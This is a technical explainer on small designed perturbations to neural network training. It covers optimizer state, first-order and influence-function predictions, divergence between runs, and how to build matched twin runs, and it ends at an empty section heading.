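# Small designed changes to neural network training, and whether their effects carry over to ordinary updates

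## What a designed perturbation is and how it differs from an ordinary update

A neural network learns through a long series of small changes to its internal numbers. An *ordinary update* is a change that the training procedure makes on its normal data with its normal settings. A *designed perturbation* is a small change to training that an experimenter introduces to learn what it causes. The experimenter might adjust the numbers slightly, give one training example extra weight, or alter a setting for a few steps, and then measure how the network turns out. Researchers often study designed perturbations because they are easier to control, but they usually want to understand ordinary training. They need separate evidence to show that a result about designed perturbations also holds for ordinary updates.

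### How ordinary training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called *weights*. A language model, for example, takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The *loss* is a number that measures how badly the network does on some data. For a language model, it is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The *gradient* lists the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Moving each weight a short way against its slope lowers the loss.

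Computing the gradient on all the data at every step would take too long, so the training program uses a *batch*, a small sample of examples. The *learning rate* sets how far the weights move. The simplest update rule is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which for each batch subtracts the gradient times the learning rate from the weights. A *seed* is the number that starts the program's random-number generator and so fixes the starting weights and the order of the batches. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the run at some step, from which training can resume.

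### Why the weights are not the whole training state

Many language models train with a more elaborate rule, Adam, or its variant AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. *Adam* (2014), the paper that introduced the rule, gives every weight two running averages, one of its gradient ($m$) and one of its squared gradient ($v$):

$$m_{t+1} = \beta_1 m_t + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = \beta_2 v_t + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

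$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t+1}}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\theta$ is the weight, $g$ the batch gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate. The hats mark averages corrected for starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The average $m$ sets the direction of the step, and $\sqrt{v}$ scales its length.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives 0.9 and 0.999 as common values of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), gives the corresponding half-life as $\log 0.5 / \log \beta$ steps. With these values, a gradient's influence on $m$ halves after about 7 steps, and its influence on $v$ halves after about 693.

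Two networks with identical weights can therefore move in opposite directions on the same batch. Suppose a weight has a batch gradient of 0.1 and a $v$ of 0.01 in both networks, but $m$ is 0.1 in one and −0.1 in the other. Ignoring the correction for the zero start, the new values of $m$ are 0.1 and −0.08. With a learning rate of 0.001, the weight falls by 0.001 in one network and rises by 0.0008 in the other.

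The *training state* has to include everything that determines the next update for a given batch, so saving the weights without the optimizer's stored memory ($m$ and $v$) is not enough. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how much this memory matters in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*. They took checkpoints of a 76.8-million-weight language model, changed either the weights, $m$ or $v$ by one part in 100,000, and trained the changed and unchanged copies for 200 more steps on the same batches. On average, the two copies' updates then differed by 0.505 of the update's size when the weights had been changed, 0.507 when $m$ had been changed and 0.529 when $v$ had been changed.

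### What designed perturbations look like

The most direct design adds noise to the weights. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a small image classifier up to a chosen step, made two copies, perturbed one and trained both to the end on identical batches. At the very start of training, a perturbation of 0.01% or a change to a single weight was enough to make the copies reach clearly different solutions.

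Other experimenters change the data by adding one example, or by multiplying an example's contribution to the loss by $1+\epsilon$, and look for differences in the trained model. The change can also affect how the model treats other data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of models, describes work by Borkar and colleagues in which adding one person's information to the training data raised memorisation of other people's information about 7.5-fold.

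A perturbation can also change a setting for only a few steps. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, raised the learning rate in one brief spike while three reinforcement learning algorithms were learning to control a simulated runner. PPO collapsed and never recovered. SAC and TD3, which had earned comparable rewards before the spike, kept learning.

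Finally, an experimenter can hold a component fixed while the rest of the network trains. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied induction heads in small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. An induction head finds an earlier match in the input and copies what followed it. The researchers kept all but one of the eight second-layer heads switched off throughout training. Whichever head was left on learned the task, but later than the full network did.

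### Why researchers use small changes

One reason to change training deliberately is that a controlled change isolates a cause. Singh and colleagues point out that checkpoints from a single run give only correlational evidence that two things appeared at about the same time. Removing a component from a finished model goes further, but it shows only that the model now needs the component for some ability, not that the component's formation produced that ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* identifies this gap in work on induction heads. Closing it requires changing the training.

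A designed perturbation may not isolate the one factor it is meant to change. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes an experiment that mixed a network's internal representations across examples during training. The paper warns that the mixing may also have altered the flow of gradients and AdamW's average of squared gradients, neither of which was measured directly, and it calls its evidence "interventional" instead of "causal". Keeping a change small leaves less room for such side effects but does not rule them out.

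Small changes also take little compute. A 200-step continuation uses 4% as much as the 5,000-step run that Liu and colleagues studied. Their method for estimating a checkpoint's sensitivity without a continuation takes about as long as 14 training steps.

The third attraction is mathematical. Let $F$ stand for a stretch of training that turns a state $x$ into a later state. If $F$ is smooth, a small change $\delta$ has the effect

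$$F(x+\delta) - F(x) = DF(x)\,\delta + O(\|\delta\|^2),$$

where $DF(x)$ is the derivative. The term $DF(x)\,\delta$ is the *first-order response*, the part of the effect that is proportional to the size of the change. Halving the change halves this term and cuts the leading part of the error to a quarter. First-order responses to separate changes also add up, so a calculation can replace many training runs. Influence functions, which estimate the effect of reweighting one example, and susceptibilities, which estimate the effect of a slight shift in the data, both depend on this.

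### What the carry-over claim asserts

Let $Q$ be the quantity of interest, such as the loss or the share of cautious answers, and let the *horizon* $H$ be the number of training steps between the perturbation and the measurement. A designed perturbation $\delta$ at state $x$ has the effect

$$E = Q(F_H(x+\delta)) - Q(F_H(x)),$$

where $F_H$ is $H$ steps of training on a fixed sequence of batches. The *carry-over* claim is that this effect also holds for a named class of ordinary updates, with the same $Q$ and the same horizon. Suppose that a nudge in a certain direction makes a model answer more cautiously 200 steps later. The claim is then that ordinary updates which move the weights in that direction do so too.

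The effect of an ordinary update also has to be measured against a comparison, such as a run that skips the update or one that makes it on a different batch, and the answer may depend on which is used. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) say in *Position* that researchers who trace behaviour back to training examples commonly conflate two kinds of effect. Some methods estimate what would happen on average if someone reshuffled the data and retrained, while others estimate how each example affected one particular run. The results differ, partly because data from late in training have more influence.

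### Five ways in which the two can differ

A designed perturbation can differ from an ordinary update in its size, direction, duration and timing during training, and in what the experimenter measures.

Size is the easiest difference to check. When Liu and colleagues changed the weights by one part in 100,000, a weight of 0.05 moved by about 0.0000005. If recent gradients agree, Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, which peaked at 0.0008 in this run, about 1,600 times the designed change. Even when the gradients fluctuate randomly around zero, the typical step is more than 300 times the designed change.

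Direction is harder to judge, because a network has as many independent directions as weights. In a model with 76.8 million weights, a random direction is almost exactly perpendicular to any given update. Kwok and colleagues compared random noise with nudges along the gradient of a fresh batch, which imitate an extra training step. At the start of training, both kinds made the copies diverge. Later, the outcome depended on the direction, and they warn that findings from ordinary training noise may not transfer to other perturbations. Findings from other perturbations may likewise not transfer to ordinary training noise. Even a nudge in the same direction as an Adam step differs from it, because the step also changes $m$ and $v$, while the nudge changes only the weights.

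The difference in duration is between a change that occurs once and one that recurs at every step. A one-off nudge enters the state, and ordinary training then carries it forward. A different order of batches introduces a new difference at each step. To first order, the gap between two runs at a later step $T$ is

$$\Delta_T \approx \Phi_{t\to T}\,\Delta_t + \sum_{j=t}^{T-1}\Phi_{j+1\to T}\,d_j .$$

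Here $\Phi$ describes how training from one step to a later one stretches or shrinks a small difference, $\Delta_t$ is the initial nudge, and $d_j$ is the new difference that enters at step $j$. Every $d_j$ is zero for a one-off nudge, whereas for a changed batch order $\Delta_t$ is zero and the entire difference comes from the sum.

Liu and colleagues tested both changes of batch order and one-off nudges. Changing the batch order produced a mean gap between updates of about 1.43, compared with about 0.5 for nudges. Two unrelated updates of equal length would have a gap of 1.41. The loss on unseen text differed by about 0.5 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) after a change of batch order, and by less than 0.06 nats after a nudge.

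Ordinary training perturbs a network repeatedly, so a single nudge tends to understate how far runs drift apart. Kwok and colleagues treat the divergence after one nudge as a lower bound on the divergence under ordinary training noise. If a nudge separates two copies, that is evidence that ordinary noise would too, but if the copies stay together, ordinary noise might still separate them. Some changes fall between one-off and repeated. An extra example in one batch changes the data only once, but with the usual settings its gradient affects Adam's running average of squared gradients for hundreds of steps.

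The effect of a perturbation can depend heavily on when it is applied. In the main run of Liu and colleagues, perturbing the weights by the same relative amount left the updates 96% apart after 200 steps when applied at step 2,000, but only 4% apart when applied at step 4,000. The learning rate had fallen in between, and across ten checkpoints it correlated at 0.984 with the final gap. Much of the apparent effect of timing may therefore come from step length.

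An experimenter who measures only the loss can miss a perturbation's other effects. The nudge at step 2,000 left the loss on unseen text nearly unchanged, but it changed the model's first choice of next token in 35.7% of cases and 16.2% of its answers on multiple-choice tests. When two tokens are almost tied, a slight shift can change which one ranks first while barely changing the average loss.

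### Sign, ranking and magnitude

Carry-over claims also differ in strength. A claim about *sign* is that if the designed perturbation raises $Q$, the corresponding ordinary updates raise it too. This is enough to decide whether a single document is harmful. A claim about *ranking* is that if perturbation A has a larger effect than perturbation B, the same order holds for their ordinary counterparts. This is needed to pick the worst hundred documents out of a million. A claim about *magnitude* is that the size of the effect carries over, within a stated error. This is needed to forecast how far the loss will move.

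If the magnitudes are correct, the signs and rankings are also correct, at least for effects larger than the error. Correct signs do not guarantee a correct ranking, or vice versa. For example, if three designed perturbations have effects of +1, +2 and +3 and their ordinary counterparts have effects of −3, −2 and −1, the ranking is perfect but every sign is wrong.

A smaller experiment by Liu and colleagues shows why ranking needs a separate test. They trained a model with about 1.5 billion weights, using the AdamW optimizer for some weights and the Muon optimizer for the rest. At three checkpoints, they applied one-off nudges to the weights or to Muon's memory and, separately, switched to a different stream of ordinary data. After 200 steps, they used symmetric KL divergence to measure how far the predicted probabilities had moved apart.

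| Checkpoint | Distance after a nudge (mean of six) | Distance after a change of data stream | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 250 | 0.00065 | 0.049 | 75 |
| Step 1,000 | 0.00094 | 0.022 | 24 |
| Step 2,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0037 | 4 |

The checkpoint most sensitive to nudges is the least sensitive to a change of data, so the ranking of checkpoints reverses. The magnitudes do not carry over either, because no single factor converts one column into the other. These results come from one training run with one change of data per checkpoint, and the shrinking learning rate probably explains part of the decline in the data column. The experiment cannot test whether the sign carries over, because the distance between two models is never negative, whichever way the predictions moved.

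## How far a first-order prediction reaches

The relative error of a first-order prediction vanishes only as the perturbation approaches zero. For a perturbation of finite size, the prediction's usefulness after a given number of further training steps depends on how those steps change the small difference between the perturbed and unperturbed runs. For plain SGD, one can calculate that change step by step.

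### How one step changes a small difference

Take two copies of a network that train on the same batches. At step $t$ one copy has weights $\theta_t$ and the perturbed copy has weights $\theta_t + \Delta_t$. Each copy subtracts its own gradient times the learning rate $\eta$, so the new difference is

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t - \eta\,\big[\nabla L_t(\theta_t+\Delta_t) - \nabla L_t(\theta_t)\big],$$

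where $L_t$ is the loss on the batch at step $t$. If the two gradients were equal, the difference would stay as it was. They differ because the slope of the loss changes from place to place, and the rate of that change is the *curvature*. With a single weight, the curvature is one number, positive where the loss bends upwards like a valley and negative where it bends downwards like a hilltop. With many weights it is a matrix, the *Hessian* $H$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the rate at which the slope for weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ moves.

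For a small difference, the gap between the gradients is $H_t\Delta_t$ plus a remainder $R_t$ of order $\|\Delta_t\|^2$. Therefore

$$\Delta_{t+1} = (I-\eta H_t)\,\Delta_t - \eta R_t,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first-order prediction leaves out $R_t$ at every step. What remains is a multiplication by $I-\eta H_t$ each time, and the product of these matrices over the whole continuation is the factor $\Phi$ from the previous section. Kwok and colleagues derive the same product and note that a difference can grow because of very strong positive curvature or because of negative curvature in the direction of the perturbation.

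A lasting change to the loss adds something new at every step. Suppose that an experimenter gives one training example extra weight $\epsilon$ throughout the continuation, and let $g_t$ be the gradient of that example's loss in the unperturbed run. Then

$$\Delta_{t+1} = (I-\eta H_t)\,\Delta_t - \eta\,\epsilon\, g_t + \text{second-order terms}.$$

Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, run this recursion twice from a trained model, once with the example's weight raised and once with it lowered by the same amount. The terms in $\epsilon^2$ are the same in both runs, so subtracting one result from the other cancels them and leaves an error of order $\epsilon^3$.

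### A network with one weight

With one weight, a learning rate of 0.1 and constant curvature $h$, each step multiplies the difference by $1-0.1h$.

| Curvature | Factor per step | Difference after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.6% of the original |
| −0.1 | 1.01 | 2.7 times the original |
| 21 | −1.1 | about 13,800 times the original |

At a curvature of 0.5, both copies move towards the same minimum. At −0.1, they move away from each other. At 21, every step overshoots the minimum and lands higher up on the other side. This happens whenever the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2, which here means a curvature above 20.

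Modest growth is enough to matter over a few hundred steps. A relative difference of 0.00001 that grows by 5% a step reaches about 0.17 after 200 steps. (Liu, Xie and colleagues used nudges of this size and this horizon on their language model.) More generally, a difference of size $\delta$ that grows by a factor $a$ per step reaches a tolerance $\tau$ after

$$n = \frac{\ln(\tau/\delta)}{\ln a}$$

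steps. At 5% growth, a difference of 0.00001 takes 189 steps to reach 0.1. Making the nudge ten times smaller extends this by only 47 steps, because the horizon lengthens with the logarithm of the size.

### Why a correct derivative can give a useless prediction

A first-order prediction can stay accurate even when the difference between the two copies grows exponentially. If the curvature were the same everywhere, $R_t$ would be zero and the prediction would be exact, however large the difference became. The prediction starts to fail when the copies are far enough apart that the curvature differs between them.

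Let the loss be $L(x) = -0.05x^2 + x^3/6$. It has a local maximum at $x=0$, where the curvature is −0.1, and a local minimum at $x=0.2$. The unperturbed copy starts at the maximum and stays there. The perturbed copy starts at $x=0.01$ and trains with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Steps | First-order prediction | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| 300 | 0.198 | 0.102 |
| 500 | 1.45 | 0.177 |

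In this simple case of saturation, the prediction is eight times too large after 500 steps. The perturbed copy has almost reached the valley floor, so the actual difference has nearly stopped growing, while the predicted difference keeps growing by 1% a step.

The derivative at zero is still correct at step 500. A nudge of 0.00001 has grown about 144-fold by then, close to the predicted 145-fold. But the derivative now applies to a smaller range of nudges, and 0.01 is far outside it. Confirming the derivative with a tiny nudge therefore doesn't show whether it holds for the nudge of interest.

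Contraction, by contrast, keeps the first-order prediction accurate. If the curvature at the starting point is 0.5 and changes at the same rate as before, the neglected remainder shrinks along with the difference, and the prediction for a nudge of 0.01 stays within about 1% of the true difference at every horizon.

### The finite-time Lyapunov exponent

The usual measure of how fast two runs separate is the *finite-time Lyapunov exponent*, the average logarithmic growth per step over a chosen window of $H$ steps:

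$$\lambda = \frac{1}{H}\,\ln\frac{\|\Delta_{t+H}\|}{\|\Delta_t\|}.$$

A positive value means that the difference grew over the window. The three curvatures in the earlier table give −0.051, +0.010 and +0.095.

The exponent depends on the window over which it is measured. If the curvature is −0.1 for 100 steps and 0.5 for the next 100, the exponent is +0.010 over the first 100 steps and −0.021 over all 200. The exponent also depends on the direction of the nudge. Suppose a network has two weights, the first with curvature 0.5 and the second with curvature −0.1. Nudging only the first gives an exponent of −0.051, nudging only the second gives +0.010, and nudging both equally gives +0.0065. Over a longer window, the growing part would dominate any nudge that changes both weights.

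The choice of metric also matters, because weights can move further apart without a matching change in the function the network computes. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned language models, the distance between two sets of final weights had little or no correlation with the loss barrier, which is the rise in loss along the straight line between them.

Exponents also vary with the starting state. Storm, Linander and Bec (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, apply the same formula to a small change in a network's input as it passes through the layers. They point out that some inputs can have large positive exponents even when the average over inputs is zero. For training, *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) reports a spread of exponents across the starting weights of a small network. From one set of starting weights,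 the difference grew exponentially for about 30 epochs (passes through the training data).

The distance between runs eventually stops growing because they can move only so far apart. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) calls this point the saturation time and measures growth only up to it. A measurement window that extends past it includes the plateau, so the exponent comes out too low. *On the weight dynamics of learning networks* (2024) instead calculates exponents from the derivative of the update rule, which avoids using a nudge of finite size.

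Sensible settings may not be enough to avoid positive exponents. In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026), nearly every starting point was sensitive to small changes at the learning rate that brought the network to 90% validation accuracy in the fewest epochs.

### The 2023 analysis of influence functions

An influence function gives a first-order prediction of the effect of reweighting one training example, which is a lasting change. By 2021, researchers had found that these predictions often poorly matched the results of actually removing the example and retraining. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) examined five assumptions as possible causes of the mismatch.

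1. The loss is strictly convex, like a single bowl, so that each value of $\epsilon$ leads to one set of final weights. Neural network losses do not have this shape. The researchers prove that a weaker condition suffices locally. If the Hessian at the trained weights is invertible and the gradient there is zero, the reweighted loss has its own zero-gradient point nearby, at a displacement of $-\epsilon H^{-1}g$ to first order.
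2. The Hessian can be inverted without large numerical errors. In practice, most of its eigenvalues (the curvatures along its principal directions) lie close to zero, and dividing by them magnifies any error. The remedy is to calculate only in the directions with the largest curvature, positive or negative.
3. The path of training does not matter. A nearby zero-gradient point may exist, but nothing guarantees that retraining would end there. TracIn, a method from 2020, follows the path instead and adds up contributions from its steps.
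4. The contributions from separate steps simply add up. TracIn depends on this, and it is false in general.
5. The derivative of the final weights with respect to $\epsilon$ stays moderate as training goes on, so a first-order expansion remains accurate.

Schioppa and colleagues conclude that the first four can be repaired and that the fifth is a real limit.

The repair to TracIn restores a missing term. Let $D_T$ be the derivative of the weights at step $T$ with respect to $\epsilon$. TracIn's account gives $D_T = -\sum_t \eta_t g_t$. The correct expression for SGD is

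$$D_T = -\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t\, g_t \;-\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t H_t D_t,$$

which is the recursion for a lasting change, summed over the steps. The extra sum carries the effect of earlier steps into later ones. With one weight, a constant $g$, a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, TracIn's sum is $-10g$ whatever the curvature. The correct value is about $-2g$ at a curvature of 0.5 and $-17g$ at −0.1. The order of the steps makes no difference to TracIn's sum either, so an example from step 1 counts as much as one from step 99. At a curvature of 0.5, the effect of the early example would have almost disappeared.

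For the fifth assumption, they bound the distance between the two runs. Let $S=\sum_{s<T}\eta_s$ be the learning rate summed over the continuation. Let $C\epsilon$ limit how much the reweighting changes any gradient, and let $A$ limit how fast the loss and its gradient can change as the weights move. Then

$$\|\theta_{\epsilon,T}-\theta_{0,T}\| \le C\epsilon\,S\,\big(1+e^{2AS}\big).$$

The bound allows the shift to grow exponentially with the summed learning rate, but it does not show that this happens. The bound does not depend on the sign of the curvature, and in the one-weight example with curvature 0.5 it is more than 100,000 times the true shift. At a fixed horizon it is also proportional to $\epsilon$, so it is compatible with a perfect first-order prediction. Only experiments could show whether such predictions fail.

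The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences, and trained a ResNet, an image classifier, from scratch on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. To measure divergence, they started two runs from a checkpoint partway through training, gave 16 training examples extra weight in one of them, and continued both with identical batches. The distance between the two runs' parameters grew exponentially with the learning rate summed over steps, quickly at first and then more slowly. In BERT's slower phase, the fitted growth rate was between 30 and 130 per unit of summed learning rate. At BERT's learning rate of 0.00001, a growth rate of 100 means that the distance grows by 0.1% per step.

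The growth rate depended on $\epsilon$, which suggests that these runs had left the linear range. If the response were proportional to $\epsilon$, a larger value would multiply the whole curve by a constant factor and leave its growth rate unchanged.

For the fading experiment, the researchers chose 32 training examples and 16 test examples. They reduced the weight of one training example at a time by 0.01 and retrained from the starting checkpoint. At every step, they recorded how far each test loss differed from its value in the unchanged run, then correlated the 512 differences with influence scores calculated once, at the starting checkpoint. They repeated the procedure nine times with different examples. In BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then quickly fell to around zero. In the ResNet, it peaked at about 0.3 for TracIn and declined more gradually. The changed and unchanged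 runs used the same batch order, so differences in the data sequence cannot explain the decline.

BERT's scores faded more slowly with SGD than with Adam. The paper proves its theorems only for SGD. For Adam, the recursion has to track differences in the optimizer's memory as well as in the weights, and the researchers only sketch that calculation. Starting from a later checkpoint or combining scores from three checkpoints made little difference.

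This fading could have two causes. The true response may have stopped being proportional to the reweighting, or it may have stayed proportional while the scores became outdated, because a score computed at one checkpoint leaves out the later multiplications by $I-\eta H_t$. The correlations are consistent with both explanations. A derivative carried forward through the actual continuation would still predict the response in the second case but not in the first.

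### Later tests of the fading result

The closest follow-up confirms part of the finding. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) continued training finished models with and without selected examples and compared the effects with several kinds of score. They used small networks on four tabular datasets, a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and BERT on sentiment. They averaged the effects over 100 random batch orders, which Schioppa and colleagues had not done.

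Scores based only on gradients were among the most accurate early in training but became less accurate as it continued. Several scores that used the Hessian kept their accuracy or improved, though they never matched the best early results of the gradient scores. First-order predictions therefore do not all become less accurate with training. The more stable scores were much less accurate for the image and text models than for the tabular ones, and the image and text models are most like the networks that researchers usually want to explain.

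Averaging over batch orders improved every comparison, and 10 or 20 orders brought most of the gain. Averaging probably helps because the average effect over many orders is smoother than the effect in one run. It therefore does not help with questions about one particular run.

In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the missing curvature term using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model's behaviour determines the data it trains on next. They removed groups of examples, trained for two rounds and checked how well each method ranked the effects of the removals.

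| Method | Rank correlation, Ant | Rank correlation, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| With later curvature | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| With later curvature and changes in later data | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The curvature term improved the rankings for both Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots that learn to move, which supports the view that out-of-date scores are part of the problem. Even so, the correlations were near 0.2 after only two rounds, which leaves most of the ranking unexplained. On another task, landing a simulated spacecraft, the researchers show two examples that looked harmful in the short term but helped over a longer horizon, so even the sign of the short-horizon prediction was wrong.

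Schioppa and colleagues measured exponential growth, but it did not appear in the image classifier that Kwok and colleagues nudged, either in the distance between the two copies' weights or in the loss barrier. The curves for different nudge sizes were also nearly indistinguishable, whereas a first-order response would have separated them in proportion to size. Schioppa and colleagues applied a lasting change to the loss, while Kwok and colleagues applied a single nudge, so a growth rate from one design cannot simply be used to calculate the linear range in the other.

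### When damping makes a prediction last

Someone calculating an influence function can prevent the predicted difference from growing by adding a positive constant $\lambda$ to every curvature. This is called *damping*, and it replaces $H$ with $H_\lambda = H+\lambda I$. (The symbol $\lambda$ here has nothing to do with the Lyapunov exponent.) If $0<\eta(h+\lambda)<2$ for every eigenvalue $h$ of the Hessian, each step shrinks an existing difference. With a constant Hessian, the effects of a lasting change then add up to

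$$\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(I-\eta H_\lambda)^t = H_\lambda^{-1}\big(I-(I-\eta H_\lambda)^T\big) \;\longrightarrow\; H_\lambda^{-1}.$$

Ma and Nyarko show that this limit gives the standard damped influence function, which is therefore the prediction for training that continues forever with fixed, damped curvature. In their test on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, accuracy rose over about 200 simulated steps and then levelled off. With the largest step size, it fell at the longest horizons, and they suspect that the simulation had left the region where the linear approximation holds.

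Damping stabilises the calculation but does not change the training being predicted. The smallest eigenvalue in the ResNet of Schioppa and colleagues was about −5, so the damping $\lambda$ had to exceed 5, while the regularisation in the real training was about 0.0001. With a $\lambda$ of 6, the calculated response in a direction of curvature 0.5 is 1/6.5 instead of 1/0.5, or 13 times too small. In a direction of curvature −5, the calculation shows the difference levelling off, while real training makes it grow. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) also notes that neural networks usually lack the positive curvature that the formula requires, and that the standard fixes move the estimate away from the effect of removing an example.

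A first-order prediction lasts longer when training shrinks the differences between the runs with and without the change. Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, propose conditions under which the derivative stays bounded no matter how long training continues. The learning rate must eventually stop rising, its product with the largest absolute curvature must stay below 1, and the gradient of the reweighted example must keep shrinking. These conditions are not enough when curvature is negative. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of −0.1, the product is 0.01, well below 1, but an existing difference grows by 1% a step.

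A falling learning rate can limit that growth even when the curvature stays negative. At a curvature of −0.1, a difference grows 2.7-fold over steps whose learning rates sum to 10, but only by about 10% if they sum to 1. First-order predictions should therefore reach furthest near the end of a run with a decaying learning rate. This fits the finding of Liu, Xie and colleagues that late nudges had little effect.

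## Building a matched pair of training runs

To measure the effect of a designed perturbation, an experimenter compares the perturbed run with a *twin run*, which matches it in everything except the perturbation. To build the pair, the experimenter saves the full training state, branches it, changes one thing in one branch, replays the same batches in both, and checks that the branches were identical before the change. The experimenter should also decide in advance when and how to measure the effect.

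Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, used matched runs to measure what a single training example does to a language model. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2, each with 124 million weights, for 9,536 steps on batches of 256 rows of 1,024 tokens. At step 200, when the learning rate first reached its peak, they replaced one row of the batch with text containing a 194-token passage. In one condition the passage told the true story of Jimmie Nicol, who briefly stood in as the Beatles' drummer in 1964. In another it told a similar story about an invented pianist, Gizmo Harrington, and in a third it was random characters. In the fourth condition they left the batch unchanged. All four conditions used the same eight seeds, so each run with a replaced row had a twin in the fourth condition with the same seed.

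### Saving the full training state

Besides the weights and the optimizer's memory, a checkpoint needs the step counter, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the position in the data and the state of every random-number generator. Saving only the weights is tempting because a checkpoint for resuming training is often two to three times as large as the model alone, as Inkawhich (2018) notes in *Saving and Loading Models*, a guide to the programming library PyTorch.

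The cost of losing Adam's memory is easy to calculate. Suppose that a run resumes with $m$ and $v$ at zero but with a high step counter, so that Adam no longer corrects for the zero start. Ignoring the tiny constant $\epsilon$, the first step then has the length

$$\eta\,\frac{(1-\beta_1)|g|}{\sqrt{(1-\beta_2)\,g^2}} = \eta\,\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.001}} \approx 3.16\,\eta$$

for every weight, however small its gradient. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) offers this as a plausible cause of the jumps in loss that follow when a training method removes weights and later regrows them. A weight whose gradient fluctuates randomly around zero normally moves by about $0.23\,\eta$, so its first step after the restart would be about 14 times too long. Resetting the step counter as well shortens that step to $\eta$, which is still about four times too long.

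Resetting the optimizer's memory in only one branch mixes the effect of the reset with the effect of the perturbation. Resetting it in both makes the comparison fair, but the result then applies to training after a restart, not to the original run. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) changed a model's weights without changing the function it computes, then continued training. The rewritten model fell behind an unaltered control when the optimizer's memory was wiped, but the gap was about 79% smaller when the memory was kept and converted to match the new weights. The learning-rate schedule also differed between the two comparisons, so lost memory may explain only part of the difference.

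### Branching without shared storage

In PyTorch, the usual command for reading out a model's weights returns a reference to the live weights. Inkawhich warns that a state "saved" this way keeps changing as training continues. If an experimenter saves a state like this, runs the control branch for 500 steps and then starts the perturbed branch from the saved state, the perturbed branch starts with 500 extra steps of training. The two branches will differ even if the perturbation does nothing, and the program gives no error message. Making a full copy or writing the state to disk prevents this.

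Loading a checkpoint can cause the same problem. A restored branch may still share storage with its checkpoint, so an update in one branch alters the checkpoint before the other reads it (Truong, 2026, *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*). Truong trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 97, then tripled the weight decay (the slight shrinking of the weights at each step) for 200 steps in one of two branches. Before running each branch, Truong confirmed that its model and optimizer shared no storage with the checkpoint. Each branch also took its settings from the restored optimizer, because the original runs had used two different amounts of weight decay and a configuration file could have supplied the wrong one.

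Speck and Shepard avoided these problems by starting all 32 runs from the beginning, so every condition repeated the steps before the change. With a change at step 200, the repeated steps make up about 2% of each run. For a change late in training, repeating the earlier steps would nearly double the compute needed for a pair.

### Changing one thing

A small edit can accidentally change later parts of the run. Deleting a document from a continuous stream of training text shifts all the text after it and so changes every later batch. Substituting text of the same length avoids this. Drawing noise for the weights from the run's own random-number generator changes every later random choice, so the noise should come from a separate generator.

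Speck and Shepard replaced the whole row, surrounding the passage with 830 tokens of fixed text. An injected run differs from its twin across 1,024 tokens, but two injected runs differ only in the 194-token passage. The researchers compared the two story conditions to isolate what a model had learned from one passage.

One story might also push the weights more strongly than the other, which could by itself produce a different outcome. The researchers controlled for this by *gradient matching*. They calculated how much the gradient of the whole batch changed when each story entered it, and chose stories that changed it by nearly equal amounts. The size of the change was 0.010698 for the invented story and 0.010683 for the true one, a difference of 0.14%. Both were about 2.2% of the size of the batch gradient. The random characters, which the researchers deliberately left unmatched, changed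 the gradient by about 10% more than the stories did.

The two changes are the same size but point about 19 degrees apart (cosine similarity 0.945), so the difference between them is about a third as long as either one. AdamW also rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so gradient changes of equal size may move the weights by different amounts.

### Replaying the same batches

If the two branches train on different data after the perturbation, the effect of the data can hide the effect of the perturbation. In experiments by Liu, Xie and colleagues, changing the batch order shifted the loss on unseen text far more than a small perturbation did.

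Setting one seed does not guarantee that both branches get the same batches. PyTorch, Python and the NumPy library have separate random-number generators, and the processes that load data need their own seeds, as PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) explains. It is safer to write out the sequence of batches beforehand and feed it to both, as Truong did.

Replaying also works for larger models if their developers have published the data and checkpoints. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) restarted training of the 1-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of the open language model OLMo 2. They restored the optimizer's state and replayed the original text in its original order, except for the documents they altered.

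### Checking that the branches are identical

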